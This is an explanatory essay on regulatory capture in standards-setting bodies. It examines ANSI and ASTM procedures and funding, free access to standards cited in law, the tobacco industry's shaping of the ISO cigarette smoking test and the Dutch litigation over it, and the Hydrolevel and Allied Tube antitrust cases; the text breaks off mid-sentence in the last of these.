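# Whether standards-setting bodies serve the public or the industries they regulate

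## What standards bodies do, who runs them and who pays

A standard is a written technical rule or test method, such as the load a ladder must bear, the way to measure tar in cigarette smoke, or the records a factory should keep. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer makes it binding. Standards bodies, the organisations that write and maintain standards, are mostly private. They work mostly through committees, and the companies that will have to follow a standard hold many of the seats. Governments rely heavily on these bodies, whose texts form much of the basis for building codes and for rules on toy safety and electrical wiring.

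The arrangement brings in people who make the product and know how it fails. It also risks capture, in which a rule-making body serves the industry it governs at the public's expense. Economists, engineers and lawyers have disagreed for decades about which effect is stronger. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, including European standards for the AI Act and a planned US standards body for frontier models (the most capable at a given time).

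Standards bodies come in several forms. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and approves their results as American National Standards, but writes none itself. ASTM International, which engineers founded in 1898, is one of the largest standards developers. UL began in 1894 as a fire-testing laboratory for insurers. It writes standards and, through a sister company, sells certification, which is an outside firm's statement, after an audit or test, that a company or product meets a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national bodies. The European Union recognises three organisations: CEN for most sectors, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications (Eunews, *Technical standards for businesses*, 2026). A self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for American brokers,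 has a wider job because it both writes rules for its members and enforces them. The industry pays for it, and a government agency sometimes oversees it.

### From proposal to revision

Wire grill brushes shed bristles, and some people who swallowed one needed surgery. After reviewing more than 100 injuries, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked ASTM International to consider forming a group on the product. ASTM created a subcommittee, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

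ASTM has its own procedures, but a developer that wants the label American National Standard must meet the minimum requirements in ANSI's *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025), which ANSI (2026) confirmed are still in force. Under those requirements, work on a grill-brush standard would start with a notice in ANSI's bulletin, *Standards Action*, and interested parties would have 30 days to comment. Anyone who objects in writing that the proposed standard would duplicate or contradict an existing one can force a meeting, within 90 days, on whether the project is needed. The developer does not have to follow the meeting's conclusions.

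The committee that votes is called the consensus body. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. The developer may not make a vote conditional on joining an organisation or impose undue financial barriers. It sorts members into interest categories, and must consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group. A member's category normally depends on who employs or sponsors them, so a consultant who represents a brush maker would count as a producer. On request, the developer must disclose each member's name, affiliation and category. European practice can be more closed. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes a complaint that the bodies drafting AI standards need not reveal who is working on them.

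The best-known safeguard is the balance rule, which limits how many votes one type of interest may hold in a committee. For safety standards, ANSI's historical criterion is that no category makes up more than one third of the committee. For other standards, no category may hold a majority. But ANSI says only that a process "should" have balance, and a developer whose process lacks it must reach out to the missing interests. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. ANSI can also approve a different formula; ASTM's regulations have long required only that voting producers not outnumber all other voters combined. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which governs a set of American standards on radon in buildings, includes the one-third limit, but also as a "should".

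The cap guards much better against an industry writing a standard alone than against an industry blocking one. ANSI's example of consensus is a ballot in which a majority of the committee takes part and at least two thirds of those voting yes or no approve. On a committee of 21 that includes seven brush makers, the makers need seven allies among the other fourteen members to pass a weak standard if everyone votes. A strict standard that the makers oppose passes with exactly two thirds if all fourteen others vote in favour, but if one of them abstains, the count is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and it fails. Some makers of a hazardous product may prefer to have no standard at all.

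The developer puts the draft out for public comment, normally for 30 to 60 days. It must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. Unresolved objections go back to the committee, whose members may then change their votes. If the text changes substantively, the developer must list it for comment again. An objector who still loses may appeal, but the right to appeal is guaranteed only for procedural complaints. For example, a surgeon who thinks the test for loose bristles is too gentle could argue that the committee never properly considered the point, but the developer need not hear an appeal on whether the test is too gentle.

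ANSI's Board of Standards Review then reviews the file, mainly to check that the developer followed its procedures and dealt with objections. It must also refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, unfair or unsuitable for national use. Approval means that the people who took part generally accepted the text, not that ANSI found it would reduce injuries.

After publication, the developer has five years to revise or reaffirm the standard. ANSI can grant extensions, but at ten years it withdraws any standard that has not been renewed. Most of the work is revision. In 2024, ASTM issued 148 new standards and 1,706 revisions. Its revised standard on eye protectors for racket sports now includes tests for pickleball. The developer can also abandon a draft or withdraw a published standard without a committee vote, which is odd given the rest of the procedure.

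Each country has one national body in ISO (ANSI for the United States, DIN for Germany) and one vote, whatever the size of its industry. National bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts and settle their own positions, usually in a national committee that mirrors the international one. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Unlike ANSI, ISO does not cap the share of industry experts in a drafting group, so balance depends on each national committee. A company with subsidiaries in a dozen countries can seek a seat on the national committee in each.

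### Who pays

ASTM collected $2.7 million in members' administrative fees in 2024, about $100 for each of its 27,610 members. The main expense of taking part is the expert's time and travel, which the expert's employer usually pays for. ASTM's accounts do not record this contribution. As a rough illustration, if every member gave 40 hours a year, valued at $100 an hour, the total would be about $110 million, not far below ASTM's operating revenue of $124.6 million.

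A manufacturer can treat the hours spent on committee work as a business expense, but a parent or a surgeon mostly cannot, which makes it harder for them to take part even though the committees are formally open. Some standards developers pay for consumers to take part, but ANSI does not require it, according to its overview of the rules (ANSI, 2025). A Consumer Participation Fund has existed only since May 2022, with ASTM among its founding contributors. Public officials also take part, and government members make up 11.4% of ASTM's participating and organisational members, according to ASTM International's *News from the ASTM Board of Directors*. ASTM's board has included people from the Tile Council of North America and the American Wood Council, as well as from the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

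ASTM gets most of its money from selling publications, which brought in $81.7 million in 2024, or 66% of operating revenue. Laboratory services brought in another $28.6 million, or 23%, and members' fees about 2%. Publishing cost only $8.6 million, so document sales pay for most of ASTM's other expenses, chiefly $56.2 million in salaries and benefits. ASTM had net assets of $474 million at the end of the year.

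UL depends on income from certification. UL Solutions, the company that tests and certifies products, had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024, more than twenty times ASTM's. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that writes UL's standards, sold the shares when UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April of that year, and kept control of the company afterwards.

These sources of income create different temptations. A body that sells documents gains when a government makes its standard compulsory, because more people then need a copy. A body whose affiliate sells certification gains from standards that require testing, and the affiliate needs the goodwill of the manufacturers who choose the tester. ANSI addresses part of this second problem by letting a standard require independent testing on safety grounds but not specify the laboratory. Neither ASTM nor UL depends much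 on membership dues, so industry is more likely to influence them through the labour that companies donate to their committees than by simply paying them to write its rules.

### How a voluntary rule becomes binding

In the United States, a private standard usually becomes binding when a law or regulation cites it, which is called incorporation by reference. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, gives the details of the policy and describes a voluntary consensus body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus, a list much like ANSI's.

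States and cities do this too, sometimes indirectly. The private International Code Council writes a model building code that cites ASTM standards, so when Philadelphia adopted the 2018 edition of the code, it also adopted the ASTM standards cited there. Because the law refers to particular editions, a city can go on enforcing a version that ASTM has already replaced. ASTM has updated nine of ten such standards that later became the subject of a lawsuit.

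The EU instead gives manufacturers a legal advantage for following certain standards. Legislation states safety requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard that supplies the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, it is a harmonised standard, and products that meet it have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume they meet the part of the law that the standard covers. A manufacturer can ignore the standard but must then prove compliance by other means, which usually costs more and leaves more doubt. Most European standards are not harmonised. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, from the German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, gives a figure of 3,614 harmonised standards out of 24,982 from CEN and CENELEC in early 2026, about one in seven.

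Standards can bind companies even when no law requires compliance. A retailer may refuse to stock an appliance that lacks a certification mark, a buyer can write an ISO number into a contract, and an insurer can refuse to cover a building whose sprinklers do not comply. In negligence cases, American courts commonly accept an industry standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of reasonable care. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most of the trade did without them. Courts can therefore find a whole industry's practice too lax, but only after someone has suffered a loss and sued.

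### Charging people to read the law

People who must obey a standard cited in law may have to buy a copy to read it. Standards bodies say these sales fund their work. Carl Malamud, an American campaigner whose non-profit Public.Resource.Org puts such standards online for free, has fought them over this in the United States and Europe.

The American litigation depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the question back to the trial court in 2018. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for Malamud's organisation, holding that non-commercial publication of incorporated standards was fair use, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*.

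UpCodes, a commercial start-up, lets users read standards incorporated into law for free and charges for extra tools. In April 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia refused ASTM a preliminary injunction against it. According to the summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the judges accepted that UpCodes copied whole standards unaltered. But they reasoned that it did so for a different purpose, telling people what the law is, and that a reader needs the whole text to comply. They could not settle the question of harm to ASTM's market, because nobody had shown them what share of its revenue comes from standards that are law. The financial argument depends on that figure, which may yet emerge at trial.

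Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, side with the standards bodies and warn that the rulings threaten the bodies' financial foundations. They support the Pro Codes Act, which was before both houses of Congress when they wrote in April 2026. The bill would let a body keep its copyright in standards incorporated into law if it posted them online for free. They also point out that, even under the bill, a defendant could concede the copyright and still win on fair use.

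In March 2024, in a case brought by Malamud's organisation and a partner, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must be able to consult them free of charge. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark, and KAN describes a shift that puts the business models of standards organisations in doubt. In December 2024 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the European Commission. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they complained, among other things, that the Commission had failed to consult them and had failed to distinguish international standards from harmonised ones.

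The court went further in April 2026, in a case about ISO methods that an EU directive prescribes for measuring cigarette emissions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) requires access to such standards to be general, effective, free and non-discriminatory, with the EU bearing the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, which they read as leaving copyright protection untouched. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would write free access into legislation, with dedicated online repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, but it still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council.

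If readers stop paying for standards, somebody else has to. KAN reports that Slovenia has turned to taxes, while the British, French and Spanish bodies now get most of their income from certification and training. Germany's DIN lets people read harmonised standards online but charges for downloads, and it stays out of certification to protect its neutrality. It is also trying "sponsored access", in which a ministry or an industry association pays so that others can read. The head of its publishing arm said that the 2024 ruling had not yet hurt its finances, partly because European bodies give only limited access. The predicted collapse has not happened, but full free access has hardly begun. The change in who pays may matter more than the lost revenue, because an industry association that sponsors a standard has a stake in its contents, which an anonymous buyer of a single copy usually does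 not.

### Rival expectations

The favourable view of standards bodies is that they draw on expertise governments lack. ASTM alone maintains 12,945 standards, on subjects from bridge cable to wound dressings, and no government employs enough specialists to write and revise them all. The people who know how welds fail, for example, work for firms that weld. If expertise is the main reason industry writes standards, those standards should follow the technical evidence about as closely as a well-informed regulator's would, and sooner.

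George Stigler gave the best-known reason to doubt that regulation serves the public in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Each firm in an industry has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, and the firms are few enough to organise. Millions of consumers each lose a little and rarely find it worthwhile to learn about the rule. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, including barriers against new entrants. He was writing about the state, but his argument applies more directly to a committee on which the firms themselves vote. If it holds there, the committee would set rules that its members already meet.

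Capture does not always produce lax rules, however. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs by more. Suppose a standard requires a test costing $1 million for each model. A firm that sells ten million units pays 10 cents a unit, while one that sells 100,000 pays $10. If the market price then rises by $1, the large firm is 90 cents a unit better off and the small one $9 worse off. The test may well make the product safer, even if the large firm supported it to hurt smaller competitors. A rule's strictness is therefore poor evidence that its supporters meant to serve the public.

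According to the "club" theory, firms have a self-interested reason to want good rules. The theory goes back to James Buchanan's work on clubs in the 1960s, and Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash later applied it to voluntary environmental programmes. Where customers and legislators cannot tell one producer from another, an accident at one plant damages them all, so the firms benefit from setting a common rule and sharing the good reputation it brings. But a member can break the rule, keeping the reputation while saving the expense of compliance. A club should therefore work where members can watch each other and expel careless firms, or where a government agency can overrule, replace or punish when private rules fail. Without either safeguard, it should attract the firms that most need a good reputation to hide poor practices.

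More than one of these accounts can be true of the same committee. Its written procedures don't show which ones apply, because a captured body can still follow its voting rules perfectly. Four questions about results are more useful for telling the accounts apart.

1. **Did harm fall?** The measure is deaths, injuries, spills or losses. Certificates issued and members enrolled do not count.
2. **Was the rule as strict as the evidence warranted?** Injuries can drop under a standard that still stops well short of what its authors knew to be feasible, so the test is what they knew at the time.
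3. **Who was shut out?** This covers competitors and new technologies that the rule kept off the market, and also the people who bore the risk and had no vote.
4. **What would have happened otherwise?** Many harms were already declining before a standard arrived. Comparisons between members and non-members can mislead through a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before the members joined. The realistic alternative also varies. It may be a government rule, lawsuits, or nothing at all for ten years. A mediocre private standard can be a gain over nothing and a loss if legislators take it as a reason to leave the subject alone.

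## The cigarette test written with the tobacco industry

The European Union's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the directive makes four ISO standards the only permitted way to check these limits. Tobacco companies filled most of the seats on the ISO committee responsible for the test method, and their joint research organisation did the technical work.

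### How a machine smokes a cigarette

Laboratory staff first keep the cigarettes at a fixed temperature and humidity so that they all burn alike. A machine then lights each one and takes a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. The smoke passes through a glass-fibre pad that traps the particles. Staff weigh the pad, wash out its contents with alcohol and measure the nicotine. Tar is the trapped matter minus the nicotine and water. Carbon monoxide passes through the pad as a gas, and an infrared analyser measures it. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, an Australian study, gives the settings. The most important is that the machine's holders leave the ventilation holes in the filter open.

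Tiny ventilation holes in the paper around a cigarette's filter let fresh air into each puff. If they supply 80% of a 35 ml puff, the test machine draws 28 ml of air and only 7 ml of smoke. A smoker whose lips or fingers cover the holes gets 35 ml of smoke from the same puff, five times as much as the machine. If the smoker also takes a bigger puff of 55 ml, the difference is nearly eightfold.

According to RIVM's *Wat krijgt een sigarettenroker binnen?*, a 2023 report from the Dutch public health institute, manufacturers often put the filter's ventilation holes where smokers' fingers cover them, and smokers take larger and more frequent puffs than the test machine. People who switch to a weaker brand still want their nicotine, so they puff harder, which researchers call compensation. Martin Jarvis and colleagues estimated its size in 2001 from saliva samples in a large survey of English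 smokers. The strongest brands yielded more than six times as much nicotine on the machine as the weakest, about 0.9 mg compared with 0.14 mg, but their smokers took in only slightly more per cigarette, about 1.3 mg compared with 1.2 mg.

Canadian authorities devised a harsher test, the intense method. The machine takes 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds with the filter's ventilation holes fully blocked, so it draws 110 ml a minute instead of the older method's 35. The World Health Organization's laboratory network wrote its own version, and ISO published one in 2018, ISO 20778. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the ISO version's settings. The EU directive still cites the older method.

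### TC 126 and CORESTA

The US Federal Trade Commission, a public agency, specified the first official smoking-machine test in 1966, with a puff that chemists at the American Tobacco Company had used in the 1930s. ISO set up its tobacco committee, TC 126, in 1968, and CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies, published a similar method in 1969. Small differences between national methods continued to change tar readings by about 10% until ISO issued a common method in 1991, after years of CORESTA trials between laboratories. The industry's power lay in maintaining and revising the test after its flaws were well known, not in imposing the gentle puff on unwilling governments.

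Stella Aguinaga Bialous and Derek Yach (2001), in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, used internal company documents, which the industry had to release under settlements with American states, to trace how this worked. CORESTA developed a method, tested it in members' laboratories and passed it to TC 126, which usually adopted it with little change. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris scientist wrote that the best approach was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA and then have it endorsed by ISO". The scientist put the industry's share of the committee at about 80%. Of the 52 people at its 1995 meeting, only seven said they represented a national standards body, and two more came from the German secretariat. The chairman had worked for Imperial Tobacco and had invented a type of ventilated filter. ISO had no balance rule to prevent this.

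According to minutes from 1996, some government laboratories outside the process were keen to have a say in it. For roll-your-own tobacco, CORESTA decided to settle the method first and then invite them to help validate it.

Company documents like these are strong evidence of what their writers knew and wanted, since they were writing to colleagues and did not expect the public to read them. They are weaker evidence of how much the industry controlled. Bialous and Yach found them by keyword search, so it is hard to tell how typical they are, and many come from Philip Morris, whose managers had some reason to exaggerate their influence. The 1996 minutes also show CORESTA holding back its own revisions until it saw ISO's amendments, so the committee did somewhat more than approve CORESTA's proposals. The authors were not neutral either, since Yach worked for the World Health Organization, which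 was then preparing a tobacco treaty. However, the attendance figures do not depend on what managers claimed, and they support the same conclusion as the letters.

The documents show how a change in the test method helped Philip Morris meet a European tar limit. By 1988 the company knew that Europe would limit tar to 15 mg, and the European Marlboro stood at about 15.5 mg. It assembled a team from 23 national markets to harmonise the test. The new ISO method gave readings about 1 mg lower, which brought Marlboro under the limit at about 14.5 mg. A manager noted in a memo that "no product change ever took place". Harmonising also had a respectable purpose. *Comparison of WHO SOPs, CORESTA CRMs and ISO Standards* (2017), written by Imperial Brands chemists, names the need for harmonised methods as a key reason CORESTA began writing them.

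Companies also used the committee against each other. In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold Barclay as an ultra-light cigarette with 1 mg of tar. Its filter had four air channels along the sides, which a smoker's lips partly closed. When the channels were blocked, the reading rose to 5 mg. Philip Morris objected that the standard test did not suit such a filter. British American Tobacco replied that every ventilated cigarette delivers more to a person than to a machine. This was true, and it was damaging to both companies. They debated the issue at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would write a new test for channelled filters and leave the measurement of conventional ones unchanged. The settlement addressed Barclay's advantage over its rivals but did not help smokers of ordinary light cigarettes.

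### What the Dutch institute measured

In 2018 RIVM tested 100 brands from the Dutch market with the Canadian Intense method and compared the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers had declared. The intense readings were at least twice as high for every brand. They were up to 26 times as high for tar, 17 for nicotine and 20 for carbon monoxide, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the Dutch lower house. The gap was widest for the brands with the lowest ISO figures, because these had the most ventilation.

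RIVM repeated the measurements in 2023 on all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands, using the World Health Organization's intense method and averaging the results of 20 cigarettes per brand. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher than under the ISO method, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. With an allowance for measurement error, three brands met the legal limit for nicotine and none met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide. The institute wants the law to require the intense method.

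### The case against "cheating cigarettes"

The Dutch foundation Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (Youth Smoking Prevention) took the 2018 results to the country's product safety authority, the NVWA, and asked it to withdraw cigarettes that exceeded the limits when people smoked them as intended. The NVWA refused because the cigarettes passed the ISO test and the law allowed no other. Fourteen other bodies joined the foundation's legal challenge, including associations of lung doctors and cardiologists and the city executive of Amsterdam. The dispute reached the district court in Rotterdam, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2020.

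In *Filter cigarettes* (case C-160/20, February 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive could validly refer to ISO standards that the EU had never published. The standards bind companies because companies can get the official text from national standards bodies, but they bind the general public only if the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. Where the standards do not bind, the measuring method must suit a cigarette "consumed as intended" and aim at a high level of health protection.

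The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their policies from tobacco interests, but the Court found that it does not forbid all industry participation. The companies' role in setting the ISO standards was therefore not enough by itself to strike down the rule. The Court also declined to consider studies of how people really smoke, because all of them dated from after the directive's adoption in April 2014. That is a proper way to judge whether a law was valid when it was made, but it is a little odd in this case because researchers had known about blocked holes for decades.

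In November 2022 the district court, the Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022), decided the Dutch case. It held that the doctors, the patients' groups and the city lacked the direct interest the law requires, so only the foundation could continue. The court ruled in the foundation's favour, finding that the ISO method did not bind the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive, and that the NVWA had to act. But the judges would not name a replacement and left that to the European Commission, as DutchNews.nl (2022) reported, so the NVWA had to enforce limits without an agreed way of measuring them.

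The Dutch government agreed with the foundation about the science but still appealed. In Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), the state secretary for health said that the tobacco industry had developed the test and that he wanted strong action, but his lawyers had advised that only the Commission could change the method. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) therefore lists the ministry and the safety authority on the same side as Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco's international arm, against a small anti-smoking charity.

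The Dutch appeals tribunal for trade and industry sent new questions to the EU Court in Luxembourg in 2024. TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing* (2025), published on the foundation's own site, reports that at the March 2025 hearing the Court's vice-president treated the 2022 judgment as a call on the Commission to resolve the contradiction. The Commission's lawyer said the Commission was listening and that an evaluation was under way. In September the Advocate General, who advises the Court, sided against the foundation. According to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court* (2025), he also questioned whether a rule that rests on unpublished standards is valid, and suggested reopening the hearing on that point.

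The foundation lost in April 2026, in the same judgment that required free public access to such standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that every party had had access to the official ISO text, which the foundation had consulted to argue its case, so the foundation could not insist on a different method. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) raises the possibility that someone who had never seen the standards might do better. Free access will probably rule out that challenge, because nobody will be able to claim ignorance of the standards, and the disputed test therefore becomes harder to contest. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026), a French anti-smoking committee's analysis, the ruling also restricts national authorities' use of other methods. The case went back to the Dutch tribunal for a final judgment,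 which the foundation did not expect to differ much.

### Whether the test works as a ranking

Defenders of the ISO method usually say that it wasn't designed to predict what a smoker inhales. When the Federal Trade Commission adopted its version in 1967, it said the purpose was to compare cigarettes under fixed conditions. Philip Morris's lawyer argued similarly in 2025 that no machine can fully imitate a person, so a test is only a technical aid to setting a common rule for the European market. This defence is partly right, because people smoke differently from one another and the intense method doesn't measure anyone's actual dose either.

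But a ranking is useful only if the order roughly holds when people smoke the cigarettes, and RIVM's brand figures give little reason to think it does. Five brands that manufacturers declared at 3 mg of tar gave 19 to 30 mg under the intense method, almost the same range as the 17 to 29 mg from brands declared at 10 mg. Karelia S crème, declared at 3 mg, gave 30 mg, slightly more than the 28 mg from Marlboro Red, declared at 10 mg. The lowest-ranked brands did stay near the bottom. Marlboro Prime, declared at 1 mg, gave 17 mg, but this meant Marlboro Red yielded less than twice as much tar, not ten times as much. The ISO ranking largely reflects how much air the cigarettes' filters let in.

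The defence became even weaker once other people relied on the numbers. Manufacturers printed them on packets and sold low-scoring brands as "light" or "mild". European legislators justified lower limits as health protection while conceding that they used the ISO method because there was no other international standard. Smokers who switched to these brands benefited little. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence showed no public health benefit from half a century of changes in cigarette design. The EU now forbids tar and nicotine figures on packets, as a Dutch minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer confirms.

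Government control did not guarantee a better test. The Federal Trade Commission kept a very similar one for four decades before withdrawing its support in 2008. The case for capture therefore rests more on the delay in fixing the test than on its original design. Companies that understood the flaw, and designed filters around it, also controlled the technical work that could have corrected it. TC 126 has since opened up somewhat. ISO now lists the World Health Organization and an alliance of anti-tobacco groups among the committee's liaison bodies, which have no vote, alongside CORESTA and two trade associations.

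Philip Morris made a better argument in 2025, that limits and methods belong together. Legislators chose the 10 mg limit with ISO readings in mind. If the Commission changed only the method, every filter cigarette in RIVM's 2023 tests would become illegal, a ban that no parliament has voted for. A new method would need new limits, and a limit of, say, 20 mg would look like a concession to the industry even if it were much stricter in practice. This helps explain why the Commission has been slow, but ISO's own intense method has been available as an alternative since 2018, and the directive lets the Commission adapt the method to scientific developments or internationally agreed standards.

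## Standards used against competitors: boilers, electrical conduit and mobile phones

Philip Morris and British American Tobacco were both large enough to defend themselves when they fought over the Barclay test, and they settled, but newcomers have done worse. In two disputes that reached the US Supreme Court, established manufacturers used safety codes to hold back new products, one through a letter in 1971 and the other through a vote in 1980. The lawsuits revealed testimony and internal memos that committees rarely publish. These cases are probably among the cruder examples, since subtler ones seldom get to court.

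### The boiler letter

A heating boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted by 1982, therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market with a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe instead. Because boiler water surges and bubbles, the level kept dipping briefly below the probe, so Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns.

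The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what happened next. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive of a boiler insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to draw a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped draft. Because he treated the reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the subcommittee. A full-time ASME employee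 signed it without checking its accuracy, and it went out on ASME stationery.

According to the reply, the code required the cutoff to act as soon as the water fell to the lowest visible level, and a time delay left no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous point. The appeals court noticed that the second statement does not follow from the first. If the water can fall by one centimetre during the delay, a probe mounted two centimetres above the limit still cuts off the fuel in time.

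McDonnell & Miller had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time ASME considered the complaint, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME's main boiler committee wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but the same letter confirmed the intent of the original reply and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974, after a newspaper article, and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for scrap value.

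A 1973 McDonnell & Miller memo recommended keeping James on because he was good at getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The writer called this a planned strategy and credited it with the company's market share of more than 70%. He was arguing for a colleague's job and may have exaggerated, but he evidently expected his superiors to count the strategy in James's favour.

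McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, with a judgment of about $7.5 million against it, although the appeals court ordered the amount recalculated. ASME argued that two volunteers had misused its name to help a manufacturer and that the society had neither approved this nor gained from it. Five justices held it liable under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes an organisation answerable for people who reasonably appear to outsiders to be acting on its behalf. Buyers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation in boiler safety. A sixth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

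The majority's argument about incentives is persuasive. A society liable only for conduct it had approved would be safest knowing as little as possible about its committees. Limiting liability to agents who meant to benefit the society would exclude people like James, who were serving their employers. Only the society can introduce checks that cover all its committees, and the Court gave it a financial reason to introduce them.

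Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to ruinous damages. He thought ASME might stop answering. He also objected that the company behind the scheme had paid about a tenth of the sum first awarded against ASME, a non-profit. That complaint was fair, but he was wrong that societies could do little to protect themselves. ASME had already begun publishing all its written replies to technical questions, which lets a competitor spot a doubtful reply and object.

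*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), a case study from the American Society of Civil Engineers, treats balance and full disclosure as conditions for ethical committee work. A balance rule would not have helped Hydrolevel, because the 1971 letter never went to a vote. Disclosure might have helped, but James's employer was already known, and he and Hardin needed to disclose that they had helped write the question.

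### The packed meeting

The steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* had a better safety argument than Hydrolevel's opponents did. Electrical conduit is tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, and in 1980 almost all of it was steel. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, had developed a flexible PVC plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. Carlon needed approval for it in the National Electrical Code, which the private National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises every three years. Many states and cities adopt the code almost unchanged, and insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories rely on it.

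The steel industry argued that PVC conduit, unlike steel, might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, where people on upper floors need longer to get out. Both sides accepted at trial that the concern had an objective basis. The jury found that Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed PVC conduit was unsafe.

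Carlon submitted its proposal in September 1978 with a report from Underwriters Laboratories (now UL). The Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) describes the NFPA's procedure. An expert panel, on which no interest could hold more than a third of the seats, first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote.

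Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against the plastic. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent several hundred dollars a vote on the recruits' fees and expenses. Group leaders told them where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the voting. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting. Members voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. Without the recruits, and with all other votes unchanged, Carlon would have won 390 to 164.

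Carlon had also asked for support from the plastics industry, fire marshals and others. But the man running its campaign learned only in mid-April, too late to sign up new voters, that members could send the proposal back from the floor. When Carlon appealed, the NFPA's board found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand.

Carlon sued, and the jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law would triple to $11.4 million. The award covered sales that Carlon lost because the code didn't approve its product, but not losses caused by governments writing the ban into law. The trial judge set the verdict aside under the *Noerr* doctrine, which lets companies lobby a government together, even for laws that hurt their competitors. Allied argued that influencing the NFPA was a practical way to influence the many governments that copied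 its code.

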